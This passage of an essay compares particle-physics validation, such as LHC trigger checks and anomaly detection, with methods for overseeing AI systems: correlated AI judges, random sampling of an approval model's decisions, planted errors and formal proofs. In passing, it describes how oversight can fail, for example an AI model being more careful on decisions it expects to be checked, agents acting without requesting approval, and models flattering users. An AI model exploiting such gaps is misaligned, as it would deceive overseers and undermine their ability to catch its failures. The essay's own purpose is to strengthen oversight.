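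For example, suppose ten studies each test whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Each has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. All ten are reassuring. If the studies are independent, this outcome is about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. An overseer who started at even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

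Now suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption about how such models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe model would pass each study as easily as a safe one. Ten reassuring results are then only about ten times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, so the risk is about 1 in 11. Another hundred studies that rely on the same assumption would hardly change this.

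Human researchers share assumptions too. The paper predicts that the problem will be worse with AI agents because they may share weights, training data and reward signals, and can produce so much research that people may not notice what the studies have in common. The paper does not measure how correlated real safety studies are, so the size of the problem is unknown. But the correlations between AI judges make it hard to assume that the studies would be independent. A mistaken safety assessment may also be harder to correct than the 750 GeV excess was. ATLAS and CMS could wait for more collisions, but an overseer may discover the mistake only after deployment.

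### Making AI checks more independent

New evidence helps more than additional reviewers. ATLAS and CMS recorded different collisions, but AI reviewers who read the same report all depend on what its author included. An overseer could have one agent rerun the experiment on different hardware with newly collected data, instead of asking five agents whether the write-up is convincing. In Just Furnish Context, where the reviewers were copies of the model that did the analysis, a separate measurement would add evidence that another copy could not.

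The new check should also not rely on the parts of the earlier work most likely to be wrong. LVD could test OPERA's clock because cosmic rays gave it a comparison that did not depend on OPERA's neutrino measurement. In the example of the ten studies, the overseer would gain more from one study that did not need the shared assumption than from many that did. Someone first has to list each study's assumptions, as physicists list their systematic uncertainties before they combine measurements, and the list will omit any that nobody has noticed.

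Rewarding a critic for finding faults can give it some of the motive that rivalry gives physicists. A critic rewarded for each confirmed mistake has less reason to go along with the author, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can work in training even when the critic and the author are the same model. But a reward cannot make a critic notice something it does not understand. Rewards may also encourage false accusations, so someone has to check whether the faults are real.

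An overseer can measure checkers' independence as well as try to increase it. Suppose two checkers examine work with 200 planted mistakes. Each misses 20, and 11 of these are the same. If the checkers were independent, they would have only about 2 misses in common. The correlation between their misses is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.5, so the second checker adds much less than it seems to. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted mistakes resemble natural ones.

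Gorbett and colleagues have a method for detecting errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. They give both models a pair of statements of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, and ask about each separately. If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on their shared errors. It can be far too low, because two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right. When the researchers read the models' internal activity, the test caught between 5% and 77% of the shared errors, depending on the classifier.

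A sceptic could reply that this will not be enough, because all large language models learn from mostly the same human writing. If everyone who wrote about a subject made the same mistake, every model may have learned it. At a correlation of 0.56, the value for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than two independent ones. If correlations keep rising with ability, the most capable checkers will also be the least independent.

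But overseers don't need complete independence. If two checkers each miss 10% of mistakes and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both will miss the same mistake 5.5% of the time, which may be enough of an improvement to justify adding the second. Physicists also learn from the same textbooks and use the same theory, yet they can still discover that the theory is wrong, because the collisions don't depend on what anyone has written. AI checkers can benefit in the same way if they run code or do experiments. The sceptic's argument is much stronger for questions that no experiment can settle soon, such as whether a long-term research plan is wise. An overseer can't measure the correlation for those questions, since nobody knows which of the shared answers are mistakes.

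## Validating the algorithms that decide which collisions to keep

The checks described so far all work on recorded data. If physicists find a mistake in a classifier or a background estimate, they can fix it and run the analysis again. But when the trigger wrongly rejects an event, the event is permanently lost, along with most of the evidence of the mistake.

Bunches of protons cross at the centre of the CMS detector 40 million times a second, and each crossing produces dozens of collisions. According to Gandrakota (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*, the first level of the trigger has about 4 microseconds to decide whether to keep each crossing, and it keeps about 100,000 a second, or 1 in 400. It runs on reprogrammable chips and uses only coarse measurements from the muon detectors and the calorimeters, which measure energy. A cluster of ordinary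 computers then examines those crossings in more detail and keeps about 1,000 a second.

The first level at CMS combines 141 algorithms and keeps an event if any of them accepts it. Each is designed to select something physicists thought of in advance, such as a muon with high momentum, so all 141 could reject events containing a new kind of particle that nobody expected.

### Triggers that look for the unusual

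CMS has added two algorithms that look for anomalies instead. AXOL1TL works with the momenta and directions of up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the momentum that seems to be missing from the event. Its neural network compresses these into eight numbers. Training pushes the eight numbers towards zero for ordinary events, so unusual events tend to end up further away. The original anomaly score was the sum of their squares,

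μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈².

AXOL1TL is an autoencoder, but CMS left out the half that reconstructs the input because the algorithm had to finish in 50 nanoseconds. In 2025, CMS switched to a version that includes the reconstruction, as Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, explains. The score is now

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where xᵢ is an input and xᵢ′ is the network's reconstruction of it. At the same total rate, the new version keeps more of most of the simulated signals that CMS tried. But physicists who search the 2024 data still need to know how the old version behaved, because it chose those events.

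CICADA, the other CMS algorithm, works at an earlier stage, on an 18 × 14 grid of calorimeter energies. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) describes how CMS fits it on a chip. An autoencoder with about 300,000 parameters is too large, so CMS trains a network with about 10,000 parameters to predict the autoencoder's score.

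ATLAS has an anomaly trigger called GELATO, which uses the momenta of the leading particles in an event. It has one network at the first level and another at the second, which examines only the events that passed the first.

CMS trains its autoencoders on zero-bias data, which are recorded from randomly chosen crossings of two filled bunches, regardless of the trigger algorithms' output. Almost all of these events are ordinary, so the networks learn what ordinary events look like. CICADA's small network also needs some high-scoring events to learn from. In Gerlach and colleagues' study, these included simulated top quarks, so the training involved some assumptions about what an anomaly looks like. ATLAS trained GELATO on "enhanced bias" data, which contain extra examples of rare, energetic collisions and weights that correct for the excess.

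Physicists set the threshold on the score according to how many events they can keep. If AXOL1TL may accept 1,000 of the 40 million crossings a second, they choose the score that 1 in 40,000 zero-bias events exceeds. Offline searches use the same kind of calibration to control false positives. It fixes the rate at which the trigger accepts events, but not how much of any signal the trigger keeps.

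CMS ran the algorithms at several thresholds in 2024. These are the CMS Collaboration's counts:

| Algorithm and threshold | Events kept | Events that no other first-level algorithm kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million | 17% |
| AXOL1TL, tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million | 12% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5% |
| CICADA, medium | 12.5 million | 2.2 million | 17% |

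The AXOL1TL rows overlap because an event above the tight threshold is also above the medium one. CICADA's numbers are small because it processed only about 1% as much data at this threshold. CMS stores events from AXOL1TL's medium threshold in a reduced format and keeps the full information only for the most anomalous ones. According to Vami, the events that no other algorithm would have kept took up less than 1% of the first-level rate, so the experiment gave up little to keep them.

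### Running without authority

Before a new algorithm is allowed to select events, physicists run it beside the live system. CMS does this on a copy of the hardware that makes the final first-level decision. The copy gets the same data, but CMS does not use its output to select events. Physicists can see how often the new algorithm would accept events and whether it runs reliably. An algorithm that accepts far too many could crowd out events chosen by other algorithms, because the first level can pass on only about 100,000 events a second in total.

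ATLAS did much the same with GELATO. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicists only monitored GELATO's first-level rate in April and early May 2025. The rate was as expected and rose and fell with those of established triggers. ATLAS then let GELATO keep about one event a second. The target is 500 a second, but Giacalone's May 2026 review still gives rates of 1 a second at the first level and 0.1 at the second.

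Physicists also have to check that the chip computes what they designed. To fit a network on a chip, they round its numbers and automatically translate it into a circuit. CMS runs a software copy of the rounded network on the same events as the chip and compares the scores, which should agree to the last bit. This comparison can reveal a mistake in the translation but not a weakness in the network, because the copy has the same weakness. Physicists can also run the copy on simulated signals or old data to find out what the trigger would have done.

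### Measuring what the trigger misses

Zero-bias data are the most direct evidence about rejected events, because CMS records them even if every algorithm would have rejected them. But CMS records few of them. The largest run used in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (Emami, Tosciri and colleagues, 2026) has 1.99 million zero-bias events. A threshold that accepts 1 in 40,000 would accept about 50 of these, enough to measure the trigger's rate to within about 14%. A rare signal might not appear in the sample.

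LHCb, another LHC experiment, has a small unfiltered sample too, and Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues (2025), in *A framework and implementation for data-driven trigger efficiency estimation at LHCb*, say that it is too small for measuring efficiencies. LHCb uses events that the trigger kept for an unrelated reason. Suppose physicists find 10,000 examples of a certain decay in events that something else in the collision was enough to trigger. If the decay would also have triggered 8,000 of them by itself, the efficiency for that decay is about

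8,000 / 10,000 = 80%.

LHCb decides what caused a trigger by comparing detector hits. In its main tracking detectors, the decay being studied counts as the cause if it accounts for at least 70% of the hits behind the trigger decision, and as unrelated to the trigger if it accounts for less than 1%.

The estimate is biased if the two reasons for keeping an event are related. Suppose half of the decays have low momentum, for which the trigger's efficiency is 40%, and half have high momentum, for which it is 90%. The true average is 65%. If the unrelated reason is three times as common in high-momentum events, these make up three quarters of the test sample, and the measured efficiency is

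0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 90% = 77.5%.

LHCb has this problem because heavy quarks are usually produced in pairs, so a decay with high momentum tends to have an energetic partner that can trigger the event. Physicists deal with it by measuring the efficiency separately in narrow ranges of momentum and other properties, then correcting the number of events in each range.

The check is better still if the two triggers use different detectors. *Measurement of coherent exclusive J/ψ→μ+μ− production in ultraperipheral Pb+Pb collisions* (2025) describes how ATLAS used events selected independently by a calorimeter to test a trigger that relied on its inner tracking detector.

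### A loss that the usual test could not find

In 2016 and 2017 the CMS trigger lost events in a way that this method could not detect. Radiation was slowly changing the crystals that measure electrons and photons, and the timing of their signals drifted. Physicists corrected the recorded data for this drift but not the signals that went to the trigger. Eventually the trigger assigned some of the energy to the previous crossing.

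*Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) explains that when energy appeared too early, the trigger could accept the previous crossing, which was usually uninteresting. The trigger can accept only one of any three consecutive crossings, to avoid overloading the electronics, so it then had to reject the crossing that really contained the energy. The second level would usually discard the uninteresting event, so neither was recorded.

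An efficiency test that starts from recorded events can't reveal this kind of loss. *Performance of the CMS muon trigger system in proton-proton collisions* (2021) makes the same point about a similar timing problem with muons. *Luminosity determination using Z boson production at the CMS experiment* (2023) notes that CMS needed a dedicated analysis to measure it. Physicists did not realise what was happening with the crystals until early 2018.

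Physicists measured the damage using events that the fault could not have affected. If the trigger had accepted the crossing three before the event's own, the rule stopped it from accepting the two in between, so a premature signal could do no harm. Only about 0.1% of recorded events were protected in this way, but CMS had also stored what the trigger would have decided in the neighbouring crossings. This let physicists count how often it would have fired too early.

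*Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) reports that the overall loss was small, about 0.1% of potentially interesting events. But in a search for Higgs bosons that decay invisibly, the correction for this loss was about 1% for events whose two jets had a combined mass of 200 GeV, and up to 20% above 3.5 TeV. Anyone who checked only the average would have missed how many high-mass events the trigger was losing. During 2018, CMS updated the timing at every scheduled break in the LHC's operation.

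### Changing conditions and known particles

Even without a fault, the beams lose protons as they circulate, so each crossing produces fewer collisions and less energy. A fixed threshold therefore accepts a different share of events from hour to hour. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) warns that such changes can shift the anomaly scores, so the networks need continuous monitoring and occasional retraining. Physicists watch the rate of each trigger for sudden jumps. A steady rate shows that a trigger isn't recording more events than before, but it can gradually start keeping the wrong ones.

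Physicists also look for known particles among the events the trigger selected. CMS plotted the combined mass of pairs of muons in AXOL1TL's events and found clear peaks for the J/ψ and the Z boson, although nobody had given the network information about either particle. Compared with zero-bias data, the peak for the heavier, rarer Z boson stood out more than the J/ψ peak. Gandrakota also reports no sign that the selection created false peaks in the masses of pairs of jets, muons or photons.

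### Signals nobody has imagined

Physicists cannot use any of these tests to measure how much of an unimagined signal the trigger would keep. To measure the trigger's efficiency, the fraction of a signal it keeps, they need examples of that signal, and they can simulate only signals they have thought of. For example, Gandrakota estimates that adding AXOL1TL to the other first-level triggers increases efficiency by 46% for a Higgs boson that decays in an exotic way to four bottom quarks. Good results on many simulated signals make it more plausible that the trigger would catch others, but no number of examples can establish a minimum efficiency for all possible signals. If a new particle produced events that looked ordinary in AXOL1TL's inputs, the trigger would keep about 1 in 40,000 of them, the same fraction as for background.

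*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) tests how well a neural network finds types of detector defect that were absent from its training. The researchers planted defects from a catalogue in short stretches of data and trained the network on only some of the types. It found 18% of the defects of the other types, while a simple scan for deviations found 25%. Adding patternless artificial faults to the training raised the network's rate to 34%, but lowered its rate on the familiar types by three percentage points. Training on varied, generic failures therefore seems to help with unfamiliar ones. But the researchers had thought of every defect in the test, so the 34% may not apply to faults nobody anticipated.

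### The bias towards energetic collisions

A known weakness of anomaly triggers is their bias toward energetic collisions, which are rare and so get high scores from a network trained on ordinary events. CMS acknowledges that its algorithms favor events with many particles, high total energy or a lot of missing momentum, which the older triggers usually keep anyway. The 2024 counts are consistent with this, since the share of events that only AXOL1TL kept fell from 17% at the medium threshold to 5% at the very tight one. Low-energy events from a light new particle could easily get low scores.

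Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025), in *DECADE*, propose letting the threshold vary, much as VAE-QR does in the offline search for anomalous jets. Let y be the anomaly score and x the momenta that the ordinary triggers use. DECADE keeps an event if y is above Y(x), where a small additional model has learned Y(x) from background events so that

P(y > Y(x) | x) = q

for every x. The trigger then accepts the same fraction q of background at low momentum as at high momentum, so an event has to be unusual compared with others of similar energy.

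In a simulated test, Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis allowed the anomaly trigger to add 1,350 events a second that the ordinary triggers would have missed. To add that many, it had to accept 1,620 events a second without DECADE, of which 83% were new, but only 1,420 with DECADE, of which 95% were new. With DECADE, the trigger became much better at keeping pairs of photons with low mass, and slightly worse at keeping some of the more energetic events with several jets. The extra calculation would take an estimated 8 nanoseconds. The test was a proof of principle with cleaner measurements than a real trigger gets, and DECADE corrects only for the properties that physicists choose to include in x.

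### A trigger that adjusts itself

Physicists currently set trigger thresholds by hand, and a major revision can take weeks or months. Emami and colleagues propose a controller that updates the thresholds continuously, using a record of recent decisions to set new ones at regular intervals. It can be designed to keep the trigger rate steady, limit computing use and maintain high efficiency for a small library of simulated signals. They tested the controller on 2016 CMS data with two triggers, one for high total energy and one for anomalies, and showed that it could adjust both without manual retuning.

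Physicists have to keep validating such a system while it runs, because the thresholds they tested in the morning may have changed by the afternoon. They have to log every change and measure the efficiency for each period. They also have to test the controller, including how it responds to a broken detector. If a fault made ordinary events look anomalous, the rate would jump under a fixed threshold and someone would investigate. A controller that keeps the rate steady would raise the threshold, which could hide the fault. The controller might also favour the signals in its library over the unexpected ones that the anomaly trigger is there to find. Zero-bias data become more valuable here because the controller has no influence over which events they include.

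### Checking a random sample of AI decisions

AI systems increasingly make decisions too quickly for people to follow. Suppose a company uses an AI model to approve or block its coding agents' actions, and the model makes ten million decisions a day. People can't review them all, but they can thoroughly examine a random sample. The share of bad decisions in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all decisions.

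If the reviewers check n decisions and find nothing wrong, the failure rate p could still be above zero. The probability of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Checks without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Bad decisions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
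| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

At five minutes each, three million checks would take one person about 140 years of full-time work. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the overseer wants to watch the results as they come in and stop at any time, e-values are safer than a limit designed for a fixed number of checks.

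The sample has to be drawn from all the cases in which something could go wrong. The timing fault at CMS went unnoticed partly because physicists usually measured efficiency on events that the trigger had kept. An overseer who samples from the approval model's log would similarly miss any action that an agent took without asking for approval. A better source would be a record of everything the agents did, kept by software that neither the agents nor the model can alter. The overseer should also choose the sample after the model has made its decisions, so that it cannot be more careful with the ones people will check.

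A company overseeing an AI can usually keep a record of every blocked action, so it can re-examine old decisions when it learns about a new kind of mistake. Physicists lack this advantage because they cannot store most of the collisions the trigger rejects.

LHCb's method can help when a random sample contains too few failures to study. Suppose an AI model reviews code, and users later report 1,000 bugs in that code. If the model had flagged 600 of them, its catch rate for reported bugs is 60%. Measuring this requires the company to release flagged code anyway, for instance during a trial in which the model cannot block releases. The 60% figure is probably too high for bugs in general, because users tend to notice the obvious ones. Measuring the catch rate separately for each type of bug would reduce this bias, but would still miss bugs that neither the users nor the model noticed.

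### Rare failures and irreversible actions

Random sampling is a poor way to rule out disasters. After n checks without a failure, the 95% upper limit still allows an average of three failures in the next n decisions. If even one failure would be unacceptable, people would have to check about three times as many decisions as the model will go on to make to bring that limit below one, which is impractical.

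Overseers can concentrate on the decisions that seem most dangerous, as ATLAS does when it records additional energetic collisions. *Configuration, Performance, and Commissioning of the ATLAS b-jet Triggers* (2025) explains that physicists use these enhanced-bias data to predict how often a proposed trigger will fire before they switch it on. Suppose 1% of an AI model's decisions involve deleting data or changing security settings. If people check 30,000 of these decisions and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate among them is below 1 in 10,000, which adds less than one failure per million decisions overall. But they would need to check about three million of the other decisions to show that those also add less than one failure per million. Concentrating the checks works only if people know where serious failures are likely, and they may miss failures that nobody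 has imagined.

Planted failures can show whether a model catches the disasters people have thought of. Limiting the damage may be more useful for disasters nobody has thought of. The first-level trigger has a fixed budget of events, so an anomaly algorithm that malfunctions can waste only a limited amount of data before someone lowers its rate. An overseer could likewise limit how many files an agent may delete in an hour, or delay irreversible actions long enough for people to cancel them. People could do the full check on a small random sample of these actions before they take place.

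A trial without authority is especially attractive when mistakes are irreversible. The AI system proposes an action, a person or an older system decides what to do, and the overseer compares the two. This works well for a trigger because its decisions do not affect the collisions that follow, although they can affect which later collisions it may keep, as CMS found. An agent's actions, however, change its situation. If it proposes deleting a folder and a person stops it, the overseer never learns what the agent would have done next. The trial is therefore most informative for separate decisions, such as approving a payment, and less so for a long project. An overseer can then do what ATLAS did with GELATO and first give the system real authority over a small share of cases.

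The deployed system also has to be the one that people tested. Companies may compress a model so that it needs less computation, as CMS did with CICADA, or change its instructions after the test. An overseer can give the tested and deployed versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the test results may not apply to the deployed system.

### When people cannot judge the sample

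The 3/n limit assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they catch only 70% of failures, the limit rises to 3/(0.7n), or about 4.3/n, and ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes 4.3 million checks instead of 3 million. The overseer can estimate the share that reviewers catch by planting known failures in the sample. But if reviewers never recognise a certain type of failure, they can't measure how common it is, however large the sample.

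Sampling gives reviewers more time. The trigger has microseconds for each crossing, whereas physicists can spend as long as they like on a zero-bias event and use the detector's full information. Similarly, a specialist could spend a week on a decision that an AI model made in a second, rerun the code and ask other models to argue against it. This is enough if speed was the only obstacle to checking the decision.

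Reviewing a sample of decisions is not enough if no available expert can judge them. Physicists get around the same problem by studying many events together and comparing them with what theory predicts ordinary collisions should produce. An overseer with a thousand AI-written research plans has no such prediction. Sometimes the overseer can follow the sampled decisions and see how they turn out, for example by counting how many approved code changes later had to be reversed. That gives a failure rate without anyone having to judge the decisions in advance, but it includes only failures that become visible, and it is available only after the system has been acting on its decisions for months or years.

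## Where the comparison with particle physics fails

Random sampling and the other practices of particle physicists depend on physicists being able to simulate a null hypothesis or plant a known truth, and on the things they study not reacting to being tested. People who oversee advanced AI may have neither advantage.

How much the lack of a null hypothesis matters depends on how people can check the AI system's output:

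| How people can check the output | Example | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker | A theorem with a formal proof | Whether it is the theorem people wanted |
| Recomputation | The origin of an unexplained number | Whether the calculation explains everything |
| Prediction and repeated measurement | A claim that a training method makes models more honest | Whether the test really measures honesty |
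| Judgement alone | A long-term strategy | Most of what matters |

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library have full confidence in the proof after computer checks, though explaining the argument to other mathematicians is a separate task.

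People who rely on such a proof do not have to calibrate the AI system that found it. It also makes no difference whether the system knew that someone would check its work, because an invalid proof fails either way. (Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can make a checker accept something false, so the protection is not quite absolute.)

A proof checker does not check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of someone who writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as meaningful. Nobody could prove this one, but if a mistake makes a statement too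 easy to prove, a valid proof of it can look like a much bigger achievement than it is.

An expert can spot the mistake in a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem at a glance, but other statements take far longer to read. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries. The formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

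The best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right is that the proof worked. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

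Sometimes the formal theorem is openly different from the main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

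Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic gave the author temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In principle anyone can repeat such a check, but few outsiders have the hardware.

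### What experts checked after the computer had finished

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In 2026 a committee of five experts checked an AI proof, provided by OpenAI, that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was whether it proved the theorem that had been announced.

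At first, the committee found the formal theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. It then wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal version. The committee could make these checks because its members knew what properties the theory ought to have. An overseer without that knowledge might have accepted the weaker theorem, and the proof checker would not have flagged the problem.

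The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Formal checking could not have revealed this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

Some people then objected that the committee was withholding the material while it checked the proof and the credit. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is valuable, but says that the physics community should set the policy, rather than the group that applies it. On 25 November it released everything it had left and marked each item as unassessed. It is recruiting more experts and cannot promise to review every proof submitted. Expert time may therefore limit oversight even in mathematics, where computers do the most tedious part of the checking.

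Someone can also accept a proof without learning much from it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that starts where one of Yuen's own papers left off. Yuen writes that checking the calculations might take an afternoon but would not explain why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. An overseer can ignore these questions if they only want to know whether the theorem is true, but not if they have to decide what research to fund next.

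### Answers that someone can recompute

ECDSA is a widely used method for making digital signatures. When the US standards agency NIST adopted it in 2000, it published a set of curves to use with it. Many of the curves came with a "seed", a 20-byte number that determines part of the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and for years people wondered whether it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. According to the best available story, an NSA employee had made them from a joke about deserving a raise.

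Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time in 1997 or 1998. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tried them as a seed until it found one that gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate version of the algorithm to verify this explanation. Valsorda had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier.

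The match could not be luck, even after a correction for the number of places searched. There are about 63 million seconds in two years. Suppose someone tries 10,000 candidate seeds for each second, or 6.3 × 10¹¹ in all. A 20-byte number has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. If a seed really came from somewhere else, the probability that any candidate would match it is about

6.3 × 10¹¹ / 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³⁷.

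This is the best case for an overseer. The answer was hard to find but easy to check, so nobody has to trust Claude or understand how it found the answer. Recomputing the seeds confirms where they came from, but even in this case it does not explain why the NSA skipped some valid ones. The algorithm gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not find the rule that excluded the rest.

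### Claims that fresh data can test

Most scientific claims come without a proof or a number that someone can reproduce exactly, but they do make predictions. An overseer can get the most from particle physics when checking those predictions.

An overseer can often create a null hypothesis without a theory like the one physicists use to simulate background. Suppose an AI agent claims that a new training method makes models more honest. The overseer trains 20 copies of a small model, using the new method on ten picked at random. Each copy then takes an honesty test that the overseer chose in advance. If the method makes no difference, the 20 scores would have been the same whichever ten the overseer had picked. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten copies from 20, so if the ten trained with the new method get the ten highest scores, the p-value is 1/184,756, or about 4.4 sigma.

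The random choice provides the null hypothesis, so the overseer needs no theory of honesty and does not have to understand the method. The overseer can confirm the result with fresh data by repeating the whole experiment with another 20 copies.

The experiment cannot show that the honesty test measures honesty. The method might have taught the models to admit mistakes in short answers, which the test covered, without stopping them from misreporting their work on long projects. Repeating the experiment would only confirm that the scores go up. Physicists face this problem too, as OPERA did when it repeated its measurement with the same bad connection. But they can test a detector on known particles, and no comparable reference sample exists for testing honesty.

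### When people have only their judgement

Suppose an AI system recommends a ten-year strategy for making advanced AI safe. No computer can check the strategy, and nobody can run the next ten years several times to compare it with the alternatives. Nobody can simulate a background-only version of the world, as physicists do with collisions, or plant a strategy whose true value they know.

An overseer could look at how the system's earlier strategies turned out, but would need many of them. Suppose good strategists succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 40%. Starting from even odds, one success raises the odds that the strategist is good to only 1.5 to 1. To reach 20 to 1 for a strategist that is in fact good, the overseer would typically need the outcomes of about 37 separate strategies. If each takes years to play out, the AI system will be obsolete long before the overseer has enough outcomes.

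Planting flaws helps only to a limited extent. An overseer can add a contradiction or a false assumption to a strategy and see whether reviewers notice, but the worst flaw in a strategy is often one that nobody thought of. People can usually tell whether a missing consideration matters once a reviewer points it out, but they have no comparable way to check a reviewer's claim that nothing is missing. In Litvak's experiment with planted errors in psychology papers, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

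Using several reviewers may not help much either. They can make the same mistake, and if they disagree about a strategy, they mostly have to keep arguing because there are no more data to collect.

Much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, falls into this category. Researchers have to make decisions that experiments can inform but not settle, such as which dangers to take seriously, how far a result from a small model applies to a larger one, and whether the evidence justifies deploying a system.

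### Is science a good model for oversight?

Some alignment researchers find the history of science encouraging. Scalable oversight aims to get AI systems to produce truths that no person knows yet, and scientists have been discovering such truths for centuries. For example, no referee in 1915 already knew that general relativity was right.

People who make this argument point to several ways in which scientists manage it, and suggest a counterpart for each in AI training:

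- Ideas succeed or fail when people try them. Developers can likewise reward a model when its solution works.
- Colleagues review each other's work. Debate and AI judges do something similar, but a reward for impressing reviewers can also encourage work that only looks good, as happened in fields where many published results failed to replicate.
- Researchers who care about a problem spend years on it and share what they find. A model could likewise spend a long time on a problem and then learn from the result.
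- Investors put money into an idea before anyone knows whether it will work. Developers could train a model to forecast outcomes, then reward other models for ideas that improve the forecasts.

Critics reply that science depends heavily on scientists' good faith. Journals and universities miss most exaggeration, and some researchers have published invented data for years. The system works as well as it does because most people who choose a research career want to know the answer. If an overseer cannot assume this about an AI system, copying the institutions of science will not be enough.

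The other objection is that science has a much better record in some areas than in others. Some research aims to improve a number that everyone can see, such as a model's error rate. Ordinary science takes more judgement, because people have to decide what an experiment means and which one to run next, but experiments keep producing results that can prove them wrong. In philosophy or long-range forecasting of society, people mostly think and argue. They have made progress, but they still disagree about centuries-old questions.

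In alignment research, trying to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users is engineering, and running experiments to find out why it does so is science. Deciding which unprecedented risks to prepare for is closer to philosophy, at least until someone finds a way to test the decision.

Researchers who are optimistic about automating this work think AI agents could run thousands of experiments on oversight methods, and people could then use the best methods to judge questions that no experiment can settle. This seems plausible, but it requires methods that work on checkable questions to work on uncheckable ones too. As with a classifier's error rate, that depends on whether the two kinds of question are exchangeable.

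The UK AI Security Institute is more pessimistic about tasks that have no clear right answer and that humans judge unreliably. If developers train a model on people's approval of such work, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people do not notice. The model may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, which reviewers are not used to looking for. The errors in physicists' simulated background do not tend towards the ones physicists miss.

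The institute also doubts that people can rely on later research to correct the errors. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment found no sign of it, but physicists gave up the idea only after Einstein's 1905 work. Believing in the aether did little harm, but someone who wrongly believes that a powerful AI system is safe may deploy it and may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

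The two sides disagree more about how much of oversight resembles the part of science with frequent experiments than about science itself. The history of science is good evidence that people can recognise a truth they could not have found themselves when they have an experiment that would have come out differently if the claim were false. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so when they can only discuss the question.

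### Models that recognise a test

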